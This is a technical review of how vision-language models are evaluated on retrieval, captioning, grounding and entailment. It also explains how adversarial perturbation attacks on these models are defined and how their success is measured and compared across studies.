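# Image-text retrieval, captioning, visual grounding and visual entailment as tests of vision-language models, and how attacks are measured on them

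## The models and the four tasks

Vision-language pretrained models are neural networks that learn from large collections of images paired with text before being applied to a particular task. Researchers often compare them on four tasks: image-text retrieval (matching images with captions), image captioning (writing a caption for an image), visual grounding (locating what a phrase refers to in an image) and visual entailment (judging whether a sentence follows from an image). Each task has public datasets with answers from human annotators, which researchers use to score the models.

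Researchers also use these scores to measure adversarial attacks. To make a model fail, an attack alters an input slightly, for instance by shifting pixel values by amounts a person would hardly notice or by swapping one word of a caption. Researchers compare the model's scores on the original and altered inputs. How they should interpret the difference depends on what the task requires and which parts of the model produced the answer.

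### One photograph, four tasks

In an example photograph of a beach, a woman in a red coat is throwing a ball, a brown dog is running towards the water, and a second brown dog is asleep behind her.

In text retrieval (TR), the model receives the photograph and a gallery, which is a fixed set of candidate captions, most of them about other photographs. It ranks the captions from best match to worst. In image retrieval (IR), the model receives a caption and ranks a gallery of images. The usual measure, Recall@K, depends only on whether a correct match appears among the top K results.

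In captioning, the model receives only the photograph and writes a sentence such as "a woman throws a ball for her dog on the beach". Automatic metrics then compare that sentence with captions that several people wrote for the same photograph.

In grounding, the model takes the photograph and a phrase such as "the dog that is lying down", and outputs a rectangle. The answer is right if the rectangle overlaps enough with the one an annotator drew, as measured by intersection over union (IoU).

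In visual entailment, the model receives the photograph and a sentence and chooses one of three labels. The label is entailment if the sentence follows from the picture ("An animal is outdoors"), contradiction if it conflicts with the picture ("The beach is empty"), and neutral if it might or might not be true ("The woman owns both dogs"). The score on SNLI-VE, the standard dataset, is the share of correct labels.

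Retrieval tests whether a model can match an image and a caption as wholes. If only one caption in the gallery mentions a woman, a dog and a beach together, a model can rank it first without recognizing who threw the ball or that there are two dogs. Captioning provides no candidates, so the model has to choose what to mention and put it into a sentence. Grounding requires the model to locate what a phrase describes, so with two dogs in the picture, detecting "dog" somewhere is not enough. Entailment requires inference, including recognizing when the picture leaves a question open, which a model can't express with a rank or a box.

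The score expected from random guessing also differs across the four tasks. Guessing gets about a third of entailment labels right if the three labels are equally common, but in retrieval it almost never finds the right match in a gallery of thousands. A ten-point drop on one task is therefore not directly comparable to a ten-point drop on another.

### Encoders, embeddings and similarity

An encoder is a network that turns an input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. *Align before Fuse* (Li, Selvaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced the model ALBEF, a typical example. Its image encoder cuts the picture into small square patches and computes one embedding for each patch and one for the whole picture. Its text encoder computes one embedding for each word of a sentence and one for the whole sentence. Another learned step maps the whole-picture and whole-sentence embeddings to lists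 of 256 numbers each, so that a program can compare them directly.

The comparison is usually cosine similarity. For two embeddings $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 when they point in the same direction, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The individual numbers in each vector have no agreed meaning. The image and text encoders must be trained to place a photograph of a dog near the sentence "a dog".

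### What pretraining teaches

Three training objectives account for most of these models.

The simplest is contrastive alignment. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, used it to train CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. At each step the model receives a batch of N pairs and computes the similarity of every image with every text, N × N values in all, of which only N belong to true pairs. For an image $I$ with true caption $T$, the loss is

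$$-\log\frac{\exp(s(I,T)/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(s(I,T_j)/\tau)}$$

where $s$ is cosine similarity and $\tau$, the temperature, sets how sharply differences count. A matching term runs from texts to images, and training averages the two. Minimising the loss pulls true pairs together and pushes all other pairings apart. With $\tau$ at 0.07, where CLIP's training starts, a caption with similarity 0.30 gets about four times the probability of one with similarity 0.20, so quite small differences in direction matter. The batches were large (32,768 pairs), which means each image competed against 32,767 wrong captions at once.

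Radford and colleagues first tried training a model to predict the caption word by word. It learned to recognise object categories three times more slowly than a simpler baseline that predicted only which words occur in the caption. Switching that baseline to the contrastive objective made it another four times more efficient, but CLIP, which is trained with this objective, does not learn to produce sentences.

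In image-text matching, the model decides whether a text belongs to an image. This requires a component that processes both together. Randomly mismatched pairs are too easy to reject, so ALBEF's training favours mismatched pairs with high contrastive similarity, such as a photo of one beach scene and the caption of another in which someone else is throwing the ball.

Word prediction comes in two forms. In masked prediction, about 15 per cent of the words are hidden during training, and the model predicts them from the image and the remaining words. In next-word prediction, the model predicts each word from the image and only the earlier words. Both teach the model to connect words with visual content, but next-word prediction also lets it write a whole caption, one word at a time.

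All of this depends on what captions record, and web captions describe their pictures poorly. Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *BLIP*, show a picture whose web text reads "from bridge near my house"; their model captioned it "a flock of birds flying over a lake at sunset". Even accurate captions leave things out. Yang, Duan and colleagues (2022), in *Vision-Language Pre-Training with Triple Contrastive Learning*, point out that text tends to cover the salient objects and skip details such as a man's clothing, so alignment captures only what picture and text have in common. Their model, TCL, adds objectives that compare images with images and texts with texts, to recover some of what captions omit.

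### Aligned and fused models

Zhang, Yi and Sang (2022), in *Towards Adversarial Attack on Vision-Language Pre-training Models*, sorted the models by architecture into aligned and fused, terms that later attack research has kept. An aligned model, such as CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder whose outputs interact only in the similarity score. A fused model, such as ALBEF or TCL, adds a third encoder that combines the outputs of the other two. In ALBEF, this encoder uses cross-attention to update each word's representation at every layer with a weighted mixture of the image patch embeddings. It produces one embedding for the pair, which can reflect how a particular word relates to a particular part of the picture.

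Fusion makes retrieval slow. The Flickr30K test set has 1,000 images with five captions each. Separate encoders need 6,000 runs to embed everything, after which comparing the embeddings takes little computation, but a fused encoder would have to process five million pairs. ALBEF therefore ranks all candidates by similarity and reorders only a shortlist by matching score. In a test of a fine-tuned ALBEF on Flickr30K, reordering raised average recall from 97.30 to about 98.6 for text retrieval and from 90.95 to about 94 for image retrieval. Most of the recall thus comes from the separate encoders even in a fused model, and an attack that pushes the right caption off the shortlist succeeds regardless of the matching score.

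BLIP is a fused model with a decoder, which generates text. It can run as two separate encoders, as a text encoder with access to the image, or as a decoder that predicts the next word. The last two modes share all their parameters except those in the self-attention layers, which relate the words to one another.

| Model | Retrieval | Captioning | Grounding | Entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | yes, by similarity alone | needs a decoder | needs a way to get a location out of the encoder | needs a classifier |
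| ALBEF | yes, by similarity and then matching | needs a decoder | by heat map, with boxes from a separate detector | with an added classifier |
| TCL | as ALBEF | needs a decoder | same design as ALBEF, but its developers did not test it | with an added classifier |
| BLIP | as ALBEF | yes | not tested by its developers | needs a classifier |

Attack studies roughly follow this division. Zhang and colleagues test CLIP on retrieval only, TCL on retrieval and entailment, and ALBEF on retrieval, entailment and grounding. TCL has the same three encoders as ALBEF, so it was probably left out of grounding because no version adapted to that task existed, not because of what it had learned.

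CLIP's case is also less clear than it looks. To ground a phrase with ALBEF, Li and colleagues compute a heat map of the image regions that most raised the model's score for the phrase, then use it to rank boxes proposed by a separate object detector. On the validation set of RefCOCO+, a grounding dataset, heat maps from the fused encoder picked the right box 58.46 per cent of the time. Heat maps from the image encoder and the similarity score, the same kinds of part that CLIP has, picked it 51.58 per cent of the time, so fusion improves grounding, but much of the information about location is available without it.

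### Zero-shot use and fine-tuning

Researchers can test a pretrained model as it is (zero-shot) or after training it further on examples of the task (fine-tuning). To classify a picture zero-shot, CLIP compares the picture's embedding with those of sentences such as "A photo of a dog", one for each category, and picks the category whose sentence is closest. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, this method reached 76.2 per cent accuracy without using any of the 1.28 million training examples.

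Retrieval suits zero-shot use because contrastive training is close to ranking image-text pairs. Visual entailment requires an added classifier, trained from scratch on labelled examples, because pretraining has no counterpart to the label "neutral". BLIP's captioning results on COCO, a dataset of photographs with several human captions each, come from a model fine-tuned on COCO captions.

Papers in this literature use "zero-shot" loosely. Radford and colleagues use it to mean generalisation to datasets the model has not trained on. For ALBEF, TCL and BLIP, "zero-shot" retrieval on Flickr30K means retrieval by a model already fine-tuned for the task on COCO. Yang and colleagues list top-1 text retrieval scores on Flickr30K of 88.0 per cent for CLIP, 90.5 for ALBEF and 93.0 for TCL, but only CLIP's score comes from a model without that fine-tuning. On COCO, the scores before fine-tuning are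 58.4, 68.7 and 71.4, but the pretraining data for ALBEF and TCL included COCO images and captions. Fine-tuning on COCO raises their scores to 73.1 and 75.6. These figures don't show how much of CLIP's deficit comes from its architecture and how much from not having trained on COCO.

Because ALBEF is fine-tuned separately for each task, the copy that ranks captions and the copy that assigns entailment labels have different parameters, although both start from the same pretrained model. A measurement of how easily ALBEF fails under attack therefore applies only to the fine-tuned copy and task that were tested.

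### How these became the standard tasks

Before 2019, researchers mostly built a separate model for each task. *ViLBERT* (Lu, Batra and colleagues, 2019) instead pretrained one model on about 3.1 million image-caption pairs from the web, then adapted it to four established tasks, including image retrieval and grounding, by adding little more than an output layer for each. It beat task-specific baselines by 2 to 10 percentage points. Testing on several tasks thus became the natural way to argue that pretraining had taught a model something general. *UNITER* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019) extended the tests to six tasks, including visual entailment, on nine datasets. *BLIP* then made captioning a central task, to show that one model could both match images with text and generate text.

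Attack researchers adopted these four tasks but seldom used all of them in one study. Zhang and colleagues left out captioning. *Set-level Guidance Attack*, by Lu, Wang and colleagues, studied whether an attack computed on one model also fools another, using retrieval, captioning and grounding. Visual question answering, where the model answers a question about a picture, was at least as common a test of pretrained models but is less common in these attack studies.

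Models of the CLIP and BLIP generation are old by now, though *CaptionFool* (2026), which covers attacks on captioning models, still gives BLIP a section. Newer multimodal chat models are large language models that accept images and answer in free text. BLIP-2 was a step towards them. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026) describes it as connecting an image encoder to a language model, with both kept frozen, so that training leaves their parameters unchanged. Developers now test chat models on some of the same tasks. Captioning carries over directly, entailment becomes a question with three permitted answers, and for grounding a model can write out the coordinates of a box. Retrieval fits worst because a model that replies in sentences has no ready-made similarity score for ranking thousands of candidates.

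## Image-text retrieval: datasets, Recall@K and unlabelled matches

Most retrieval scores for vision-language models come from two photograph collections, Flickr30K and MSCOCO (COCO). Flickr30K contains pictures from the photo-sharing site Flickr. COCO has about 123,000 pictures, many crowded with objects. Annotators wrote five captions for each picture in both collections, so COCO is also used as a captioning dataset.

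The Karpathy split, introduced by Andrej Karpathy and Fei-Fei Li in 2015, fixes which images are for training and which are for testing. *Crisscrossed Captions* (Parekh, Baldridge and colleagues, 2020) reports that the COCO split has 82,000 images for training and 5,000 each for development and testing, with five times as many captions as images in each part. Flickr30K's test set has 1,000 images. Some papers divide COCO's test set into five galleries of 1,000 images and average the five scores, so "COCO 1K" and "COCO 5K" scores are not comparable even though they use the same images.

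### Computing Recall@K

For a query $q$, let $P(q)$ be the set of its labelled matches and $\operatorname{rank}_q(c)$ the position at which the model places candidate $c$. Over a set of queries $Q$,

$$\text{R@}K=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\mathbf{1}\Big[\min_{c\in P(q)}\operatorname{rank}_q(c)\le K\Big]$$

The bracket is 1 if the highest-ranked match is in the top $K$ and 0 otherwise. $K$ is usually 1, 5 or 10. On COCO 5K, TR uses 5,000 images as queries and 25,000 captions as the gallery, with five labelled matches per query. IR uses the captions as queries and the images as the gallery, with one labelled match per query. In TR, a model that ranks one of an image's captions first and the other four near position 9,000 still scores 1 for that image.

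Column names vary between papers. "Text recall" usually means TR, but *When AUC Meets Generative Reconstruction* (2026) labels TR "Image@5", because the query is an image, and IR "Text@5".

As a small example, take three photographs with two captions each. Picture A is the beach scene with the woman throwing a ball, B shows a dog swimming in the sea, and C shows a man carrying a surfboard across the sand. A model computes these (invented) similarities:

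| Caption | Written for | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman throws a ball for a dog | A | 0.34 | 0.24 | 0.21 |
| A fine day by the sea | A | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.26 |
| A dog swims through the waves | B | 0.21 | 0.35 | 0.13 |
| A wet dog | B | 0.25 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| A man carries a surfboard | C | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.33 |
| A person on the beach | C | 0.29 | 0.17 | 0.27 |

TR ranks the captions in each column. The highest value in each column belongs to a caption written for that picture, so R@1 is 3/3, or 100 per cent. IR ranks the pictures in each row. Four of the six captions have their highest value under the right picture, so R@1 is 67 per cent. "A person on the beach" has its own picture in second place, which raises R@2 to 83 per cent, and "A fine day by the sea" has its own picture last.

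The same model finds TR easier than IR because in TR it only needs to find the most distinctive of an image's five captions, while in IR every caption is a query, however vague. The usual explanation is that an image has five right answers and a caption only one, but the TR gallery also has five times as many candidates, so a random ranking has the same one-in-a-thousand chance of a correct top result in both directions on Flickr30K. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) measured R@1 on COCO 5K at 50.3 per cent for TR and 30.1 for IR with a small version of CLIP, and at 81.4 and 63.5 with BLIP.

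Gallery size affects Recall@K because extra wrong candidates can lower the right match's rank but never raise it. In *ECCV Caption*, Chun, Kim and colleagues (2022) scored 25 models on the 1K and 5K versions of the COCO test. Averaged over text retrieval and image retrieval, R@1 fell from 59.5 per cent on COCO 1K to 40.3 per cent on COCO 5K for the small CLIP, and from 86.1 to 73.1 per cent for BLIP.

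### Shortlists and reranking

Fused models such as ALBEF rerank only a shortlist, which saves even more work on COCO than on Flickr30K because COCO's test set has 125 million image-caption pairs. Chun and colleagues report that VinVL, which has to process each pair jointly, took 25 hours on one graphics processor to rank them all, while VSE++, which has separate encoders, took one minute.

In the example above, suppose the shortlist for each caption holds two pictures. For "A person on the beach" it holds A and C, and the matching head, the part of the model that scores a pair jointly, can still put C first. For "A fine day by the sea" it holds C and B, so the right picture is missing and reranking cannot recover it. After reranking, IR R@1 can therefore be at most 83 per cent, which is R@2 of the similarity ranking. In general, with a shortlist of length $k$, no score after reranking can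 exceed R@$k$ of the first stage.

Reranking can also lower a score if the matching head moves a wrong candidate above the right one. Published R@1 figures for fused models therefore depend on both the model and the length of the shortlist. *VeRVE* (2026), a video retrieval system, still uses this design. It keeps the 50 candidates with the highest cosine similarity and reorders them with a separate ranking model, and its results include scores with and without reranking.

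### Matches that nobody labelled

Both of the IR misses in the example are debatable. "A person on the beach" also describes the woman throwing the ball, but the annotator wrote it while looking at the man with the surfboard, so only that picture counts as correct. The real datasets have the same problem on a large scale. A COCO caption such as "A herd of zebras standing together in the field" fits many photographs but has only one labelled match.

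There are too many possible image-caption pairs to check by hand, so researchers looking for the missing matches must first pick likely candidates. Parekh and colleagues did this indirectly, using caption similarity to choose pairs of images and image similarity to choose pairs of captions. People rated how alike the two items in each pair were. From the highest-rated pairs, the researchers built new image-caption pairs by joining one image to a caption written for the other. Five people rated each new pair from 0 to 5, and an average of 3 or more counted as a match. The resulting dataset, Crisscrossed Captions (CxC), has ratings for 267,095 pairs, including image-image and caption-caption pairs. Chun and colleagues count 35,585 image-caption matches in CxC, compared with 25,000 in COCO.

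Adding the matches that CxC found raised scores only slightly. R@1 for VSE++ rose from 41.3 to 43.1 per cent in text retrieval and from 30.3 to 32.5 per cent in image retrieval. The ranking of the models also barely changed, which could mean that missing labels are harmless or that CxC found too few of them.

Chun and colleagues' results support the second reading. They used 1,261 images and 1,333 captions from COCO's test set as queries and collected the top five results for each query from five retrieval models. Crowd workers judged 43,200 of these pairs and accepted 21,995, about half. With CxC's matches added, an image in the resulting dataset has 17.9 matching captions on average instead of 5, and a caption has 8.5 matching images instead of 1. COCO's labels were nearly always right, but they covered only 21 per cent of the captions that people accepted for an image and 14 per cent of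 the images that people accepted for a caption. CxC's labels covered 23 and 16 per cent, respectively.

With that many matches per query, Recall@K ignores most of what a model retrieves. Chun and colleagues proposed mAP@R instead. If a query has $R$ matches, the score looks at the top $R$ results:

$$\text{AP@}R=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{i=1}^{R}\text{rel}(i)\,P(i)$$

Here $\text{rel}(i)$ is 1 if the result in place $i$ is a match and 0 if not, and $P(i)$ is the share of matches among the first $i$ results. The average over all queries is mAP@R. For a query with eight matches, a list with a match only in first place scores 100 on R@1 and 12.5 on mAP@R. A list that is wrong in first place and right in the next seven scores 0 on R@1 and 66.0 on mAP@R. When Chun and colleagues asked people to compare such lists, participants strongly preferred the second kind.

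The ranking of the 25 models depends heavily on the measure. Kendall's τ compares two rankings and runs from 1 (same order) to −1 (reversed). It was 1.00 to two decimals between R@1 on COCO 5K and R@1 on CxC, but 0.39 between R@1 on COCO 5K and mAP@R on the new labels, which means that about three in ten pairs of models changed places. The largest CLIP in the comparison scored 46.4 on COCO R@1, against 38.0 for PCME, a model trained only on COCO, but on mAP@R it scored 28.0 against PCME's 37.1. BLIP had the highest COCO R@1, at 73.1, but its mAP@R of 40.5 was slightly below that of VSRN, whose COCO R@1 was 46.7.

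The new ranking is also biased towards the five models that proposed candidates. PCME and VSRN were among them, so people checked all of their top-five results, while a correct result that only BLIP found still counts as wrong. Chun and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of proposing models can shift the ranking, which is why they used five. The bias makes a gap of two points weak evidence that one model is better, but it can't explain the whole ranking, since the small CLIP was also one of the five and scored only 26.8 on mAP@R.

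The plain R@1 scores on the new labels are perhaps more useful. BLIP's top result matched the query in 91.0 per cent of cases, compared with 73.1 per cent on COCO 5K. If the sampled queries are typical, about two thirds of BLIP's apparent errors on COCO were correct answers that nobody had labelled. Some of those answers matched only partly, because the workers could also accept a pair as partially right.

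### Does high recall require understanding the sentence?

Missing labels make models look worse than they are. Another objection to these datasets is that they overstate what models can do, because a model can often find the right caption from its nouns alone, as with the beach photograph.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues tested this by shuffling the words of every caption and running retrieval again. The R@1 scores, in per cent, were:

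| | COCO TR | COCO IR | Flickr30K TR | Flickr30K IR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP, original captions | 81.4 | 63.5 | 97.2 | 86.9 |
| BLIP, all words shuffled | 69.0 | 50.5 | 90.2 | 77.0 |
| CLIP, original captions | 50.3 | 30.1 | 78.4 | 59.1 |
| CLIP, all words shuffled | 34.1 | 20.5 | 58.7 | 42.3 |

CLIP's TR score fell by 16 points on COCO and 20 on Flickr30K, so it is hard to agree with them that the losses are marginal. Part of the drop may have little to do with meaning, since text encoders seldom see scrambled sentences in training. But BLIP still found a correct caption for nine in ten Flickr30K images when the words in every caption were scrambled, so a high score on Flickr30K can't be evidence that a model uses word order.

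To test word order directly, the same researchers built ARO (Attribution, Relation and Order), with more than 50,000 cases. The model sees a picture and must choose between the true caption and an altered one, such as "the grass is eating the horse", so guessing scores 50 per cent. On the 23,937 cases about relations, CLIP and BLIP both averaged 59 per cent across the relation types, while X-VLM, another pretrained model, averaged 73 per cent. No pretrained model scored above 52 per cent on "to the left of" and "to the right of". On attributes ("the crouched cat and the open door" against "the open cat and the crouched door"), BLIP scored 88 per cent and CLIP 62 per cent.

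As a remedy, they proposed fine-tuning CLIP with hard negatives, which are wrong captions that differ only slightly from the right one. The resulting model, NegCLIP, scored 80 per cent on relations.

Much of ARO can be solved without the image, because many of its wrong captions are implausible, such as one that says the grass is eating the horse. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested two text-only models on ARO and two similar benchmarks, one that judges whether a sentence is plausible and another that judges its grammar. On 9 of the 10 tasks, one of these models beat all 17 CLIP models. The low scores of CLIP and BLIP on ARO are still informative, because a model that can't reject an absurd caption is clearly not processing its wording closely. High scores are harder to interpret, because a model trained on hard negatives may only have learned to avoid odd sentences.

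Hsieh and colleagues then built a cleaner test, SugarCrepe, with 7,512 cases based on COCO. ChatGPT wrote the wrong captions and was told to keep them sensible and fluent, and people removed any that happened to fit the picture. The researchers then discarded cases until the plausibility and grammar models preferred the wrong caption as often as the right one. On the remaining cases, the gain from fine-tuning on hard negatives mostly disappeared. When a program made the wrong captions by swapping words, accuracy was 68.8 per cent after ordinary fine-tuning and 94.5 after fine-tuning on such swaps. On SugarCrepe's swapped captions, the scores were 70.8 and 76.2, while people scored 99.5.

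*SugarCrepe* did not settle the matter. *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models* (2023) reported that text-only baselines fail on it, but two years later Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025), in *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, found one that does well. They trained a captioning model, fine-tuned it on COCO captions, and then gave it only the two sentences and no picture. It chose whichever sentence it found more probable per word. Its average was 82.4 per cent, against 72.9 for the small CLIP. Broken down by how the wrong caption differs from the right one, the scores were:

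| Change to the caption | CLIP | Captioner without the picture | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replace an object | 90.9 | 71.6 | 100 |
| Replace an attribute | 80.0 | 74.0 | 99 |
| Replace a relation | 69.2 | 81.6 | 97 |
| Swap two objects | 61.4 | 74.4 | 99 |
| Swap two attributes | 64.0 | 78.4 | 100 |
| Add an object | 77.2 | 97.8 | 99 |
| Add an attribute | 68.2 | 99.3 | 99 |

SugarCrepe's right captions come from people and its wrong ones from ChatGPT, and wrong captions made by adding words are also longer. Filtering with two text models removed only the clues those models could detect. CLIP beats the captioner only when the wrong caption replaces an object or attribute, so those cases give the best evidence that a model uses the picture. Udandarao and colleagues recommend taking right and wrong captions from the same source, and having models match several pictures and captions at once,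 so that each caption is right for one picture and wrong for another.

Other researchers kept the single picture and added a second correct caption. In SugarCrepe++, both correct captions must score above the incorrect one. According to *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026), methods that depend on custom hard negatives do substantially worse under this rule. *The Hard Positive Truth about Vision-Language Compositionality* (2024) raises the same suspicion, that models learn to penalize any small change to a caption. It uses "hard positives", altered captions that still fit the picture, which such a model would wrongly score low.

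### Embeddings from chat models, and newer tests

Developers now also turn multimodal chat models into embedding models, which can produce the similarity scores that retrieval needs. In *MLLMCLIP*, Kim, Wu and colleagues (2026) compared several of these embedding models with the chat models they were built from. On SugarCrepe, the chat model Qwen3-VL-2B chose the right caption 94.5 per cent of the time, and the embedding model based on it 83.0 per cent. For Qwen2-VL-2B, the figures were 92.2 and 72.7 per cent. Kim and colleagues conclude that tuning a chat model to produce embeddings weakens its understanding of how words combine.

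The two kinds of model took slightly different tests, however. The chat model saw both captions together in a multiple-choice question, so it could also compare them as sentences, and a captioner without the picture gets 82.4 per cent by doing only that. The embedding model had to score each caption separately. The multiple-choice format also adds noise. LLaVA-1.6, an older chat model, was right 95.6 per cent of the time when the correct caption came first and 74.3 per cent when it came second. Kim and colleagues' figures do show that building on a strong chat model doesn't guarantee embeddings that distinguish similar captions, which matters because retrieval over a large gallery uses the embeddings.

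They also trained small CLIP models from scratch to imitate the internal representations of a chat model. SugarCrepe accuracy rose from 59.7 per cent to about 72 with the better teachers. Winoground, where a model has to match two pictures with two captions made of the same words, is close to what Udandarao and colleagues recommend. Accuracy on it rose only from 7 to at most 8.

Flickr30K has little room left to show progress. In text retrieval (TR), the 2022 model BLIP missed only 28 of the 1,000 images at R@1 and one at R@5. In image retrieval (IR), its R@1 is 13 points below the maximum. COCO seems to leave more room, with 19 points in TR and 37 in IR. But if most of BLIP's misses there are unlabelled matches, a newer model could gain several points just by getting better at guessing which of several fitting images the annotator was describing.

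Newer benchmarks mostly widen the task. M-BEIR combines 10 datasets from news, fashion, Wikipedia and other areas into 16 retrieval tasks, where queries and candidates can be texts, images or both. *Generative Universal Multimodal Retrieval with Dual-role Identifiers* (2026) explains that researchers run it either with a separate gallery for each dataset or with all candidates in one pool, where a caption query is also compared with news articles and product photographs. *Autoregressive Retriever* (2026) adds tests with long captions (ShareGPT4V and Urban-1K), queries that combine an image and a text (CIRCO and GeneCIS), and whole dialogues as queries. Long captions fit fewer pictures by accident, which should reduce the number of unlabelled matches.

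COCO is still in use, though. It is one of M-BEIR's ten datasets, and several of the other new tests reuse its images, so *Autoregressive Retriever* warns that a model with "zero-shot" results on them may already have seen the images.

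## How an attack on these models is set up

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly and deliberately to make a model get it wrong. Random noise of the same size rarely causes an error, because the effects of many small random changes mostly cancel out. An attack instead uses a model to compute the changes, so that their effects add up. The perturbation budget limits how much the attack may change the input, and researchers define it differently for images and for text.

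### How large the changes are

A digital photograph stores three colour values for each pixel, each between 0 and 255. The image budget $\epsilon_v$ limits the change to any one of these values:

$$\|v'-v\|_\infty\le\epsilon_v$$

Here $v$ is the original image, $v'$ is the altered one, and the left side is the largest change to any value in the picture. Programs usually rescale the values to lie between 0 and 1, so a budget of 2/255 means two steps on the original scale. A pixel with a red value of 210 can end up anywhere from 208 to 212. An attack may change every value in the picture, and a picture of 224 × 224 pixels, the size that CLIP takes, has 150,528 of them.

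The most common budget is 2/255. Zhang and colleagues used it in 2022, and *On Success and Simplicity* (Ren, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) still uses it as the standard setting, with further tests at 8/255 and 16/255, where attacks succeed more often. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Vision-Language Pre-trained Models* (Zhang, Huang and Bai, 2024) gives its attack, ETU, a budget of 12/255. *VLATTACK* (Yin, Ye and colleagues, 2023) allows 16/255 on most tasks but only 4/255 on grounding, where even a small shift in a box's coordinates can affect the result and a tighter budget shows the differences between methods better. Success rates from papers with such different budgets are not comparable.

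At 2/255 the altered photograph looks the same as the original to a person. Ren and colleagues compared four attacks and found that the structural similarity (SSIM) between original and altered images averaged between 0.98 and 0.99. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and pattern, and equals 1 for identical images. At 12/255 or 16/255 each pixel value can change by up to 5 or 6 per cent of its full range, and an attentive viewer may notice a grain in smooth areas such as the sky. The human judges in Yin and colleagues' study saw the original picture and question with the model's answer after the attack, and decided whether the answer was wrong, so the study doesn't show how visible the changes are.

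An attack can't shift a word by a small amount, so the text budget $\epsilon_t$ is the number of words it may replace, nearly always one. The replacement is obvious to a reader who has the original caption, but may look normal without it. In one of Yin and colleagues' examples, replacing "kid" with "child" had no effect on the model, but replacing "small" with "cute" made it answer wrongly. Another of their altered questions asks what material a table is "make of", which looks like a typing error.

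An attack that replaces one word changes a tenth of a ten-word caption. In RefCOCO, a grounding dataset, it changes more than a quarter of the average phrase, which is only 3.57 words long according to Yin and colleagues. Most papers limit only the number of words replaced, so the new word may change what the sentence means. Yin and colleagues also discard any altered sentence whose similarity to the original, measured with a separate text encoder, is below 0.95.

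### Why attacks push embeddings apart

Attacks on image classifiers usually look for changes to an image that lower the model's score for the correct label, such as "dog". Retrieval has no such labels, only captions that the model compares with the image, so Zhang and colleagues attack the embeddings instead.

In its simplest form, the attack looks for an altered image $v'$ and an altered caption $t'$ that the model considers as dissimilar as possible:

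$$\min_{v',\,t'}\ \cos\big(f_I(v'),\,f_T(t')\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\|v'-v\|_\infty\le\epsilon_v,\quad n(t',t)\le\epsilon_t$$

Here $f_I$ is the image encoder and $f_T$ is the text encoder, so the attack minimises the same cosine similarity that a model such as CLIP uses for ranking. $n(t',t)$ counts the words that differ between the altered caption $t'$ and the original $t$. The two conditions are the budgets. An attack on the image alone keeps $t'=t$, and one on the text alone keeps $v'=v$.

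The formula doesn't include ranks or other candidates, although retrieval scores depend on both. In the earlier example with three photographs, the beach picture had a similarity of 0.34 with "A woman throws a ball for a dog" and 0.29 with "A person on the beach", which belongs to another picture. If an attack lowers only the first value, to 0.30, R@1 doesn't change. If it lowers that value to 0.28, the wrong caption ranks first and the attack succeeds. How much an attack must lower the correct match's similarity therefore depends on how close the nearest wrong candidate is, and a larger gallery usually contains a closer one.

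In a fused model such as ALBEF, an attack can instead push the joint embedding of the altered image and text away from that of the original pair. Zhang and colleagues compared attacking the separate embeddings with attacking the joint one. In text retrieval on Flickr30K, where ALBEF uses both kinds of embedding, success rates at R@1 were nearly equal, at 66.4 and 65.7 per cent. In visual entailment, where the classifier uses the joint embedding, the success rate was 39.5 per cent for attacks on the separate embeddings and 52.7 per cent for attacks on the joint one.

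Entailment has three labels, though, and an attack can target their scores instead. When Zhang and colleagues did this, altering the image and sentence independently succeeded 70.6 per cent of the time. A success rate therefore depends partly on how well the attack's objective fits the task, and results from an attack built for retrieval will probably understate how easily an attacker could make the same model fail at entailment.

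### What a results table has to specify

Lu and colleagues report that their attack, SGA, has a success rate of 97.2 per cent against ALBEF and 45.4 per cent against TCL, both in text retrieval at R@1 on Flickr30K. The two tests use the same definition of success and the same budgets, but the attacker has different access to each model.

Lu and colleagues used SGA as a white-box attack on ALBEF, computing the changes to images and captions with full access to the model they then tested. They also used it as a transfer attack on TCL, computing the changes on ALBEF (the surrogate) and giving TCL (the target) only the finished images and captions. Transfer is the more realistic case when a company keeps its model's parameters secret. Tables of transfer results usually include white-box results too, in the cells where the surrogate and target are the same. Lu and colleagues mark these with an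 asterisk, and Ren and colleagues print them in grey.

An attack can fit its surrogate too closely. SGA alters the caption, then the image, and then the caption again. Ren and colleagues ran it with and without the last step, using ALBEF as the surrogate. The full attack did better on its own objective, lowering the average similarity between altered images and captions on ALBEF to −0.093, compared with −0.083 without the last step. But it succeeded less often against CLIP, at 32.4 per cent compared with 35.7. A strong white-box result is therefore weak evidence that an attack will work on other models.

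The names of the surrogate and target models don't always show what access the attacker had. Lu and colleagues also computed altered images on a copy of ALBEF fine-tuned for retrieval and scored them on another copy fine-tuned for grounding, which is closer to a transfer attack than to a white-box one. VLATTACK is another intermediate case. The attacker has full access to a public pretrained model, but not to the parameters of the target, a version that someone else has fine-tuned. The attacker can still send inputs to the target and check its answers, and keeps trying until an answer changes or the step limit is reached. An ordinary transfer attack gets one attempt, so the success rates of the two are hard to compare.

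A table also has to show whether the attack altered the image, the text or both. Zhang and colleagues found that attacks altering both were stronger than attacks altering only one, on all three tasks they tested. In retrieval, altering both means changing the query and its right answer. Someone who uploads a picture to a search service controls the picture but usually not the captions it should match, so image-only results better reflect that situation. In captioning, an attack can only alter the image.

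Most attacks compute a new perturbation for every input, but a universal attack computes one and adds it to all inputs. Fang, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *One Perturbation is Enough*, point out that per-input attacks need a lot of computation, whereas an attacker can apply a universal perturbation to a new picture with almost none. A universal perturbation is harder to find because it can't rely on the details of any one picture. This probably explains part of why ETU uses a budget of 12/255 while the per-input attacks use 2/255.

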